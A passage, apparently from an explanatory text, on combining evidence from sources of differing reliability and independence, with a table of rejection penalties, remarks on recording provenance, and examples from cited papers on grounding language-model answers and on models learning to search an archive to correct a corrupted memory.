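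| Support for "a swallow has no feathers" | Penalty for rejecting it | Solver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One source, 95% reliable | 2.94 | Rejects the report |
| One source, 99% reliable | 4.60 | Accepts it |
| Two independent sources, each 95% reliable | 5.89 | Accepts it |
| Two such sources, one copied from the other, counted once | 2.94 | Rejects the report |
| Any source, with infinite weight | Infinite | Accepts it |

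As with Lewis's witnesses, a second source adds support only if it is independent of the first. If one source copied the other, a solver without that information still adds both penalties.

A system therefore needs to record where its evidence came from. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) notes that two systems can retrieve the same facts but attach different dates, origins and degrees of confidence to them. It defines a score for how well an answer fits the retrieved evidence, and stresses that a good score doesn't indicate that the answer is true.

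When penalties are finite, a model's overconfidence can outweigh a correct source. Suppose the model were wrong about two linked statements but gave each a confidence of 0.99. Changing both would carry a penalty of 9.19, while rejecting a correct source that was 99% reliable would carry a penalty of only 4.60, so the repair would keep the false statements. Labelled data can reveal this overconfidence and show how reliable a source is.

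Another source can also change how much weight an earlier one gets. In a single-claim example from Marinescu and colleagues, one supporting passage alone would, by their formulas, give the claim a probability of 0.80. A second passage that contradicts the claim lowers this to 0.32. A third passage has no bearing on the claim itself but contradicts the second, which raises the probability to 0.59. If the designer had made the second passage unbreakable, the third could not have weakened it.

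Models can learn to look for outside evidence. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) studies models that receive guidance which may be wrong. In one case, a model had a corrupted memory and an archive it could search. Before training, the model copied the error from the memory. After training, it searched the archive and replaced the error with the correct item. No attempt with a corrupted memory produced a correct answer unless the model searched the archive.
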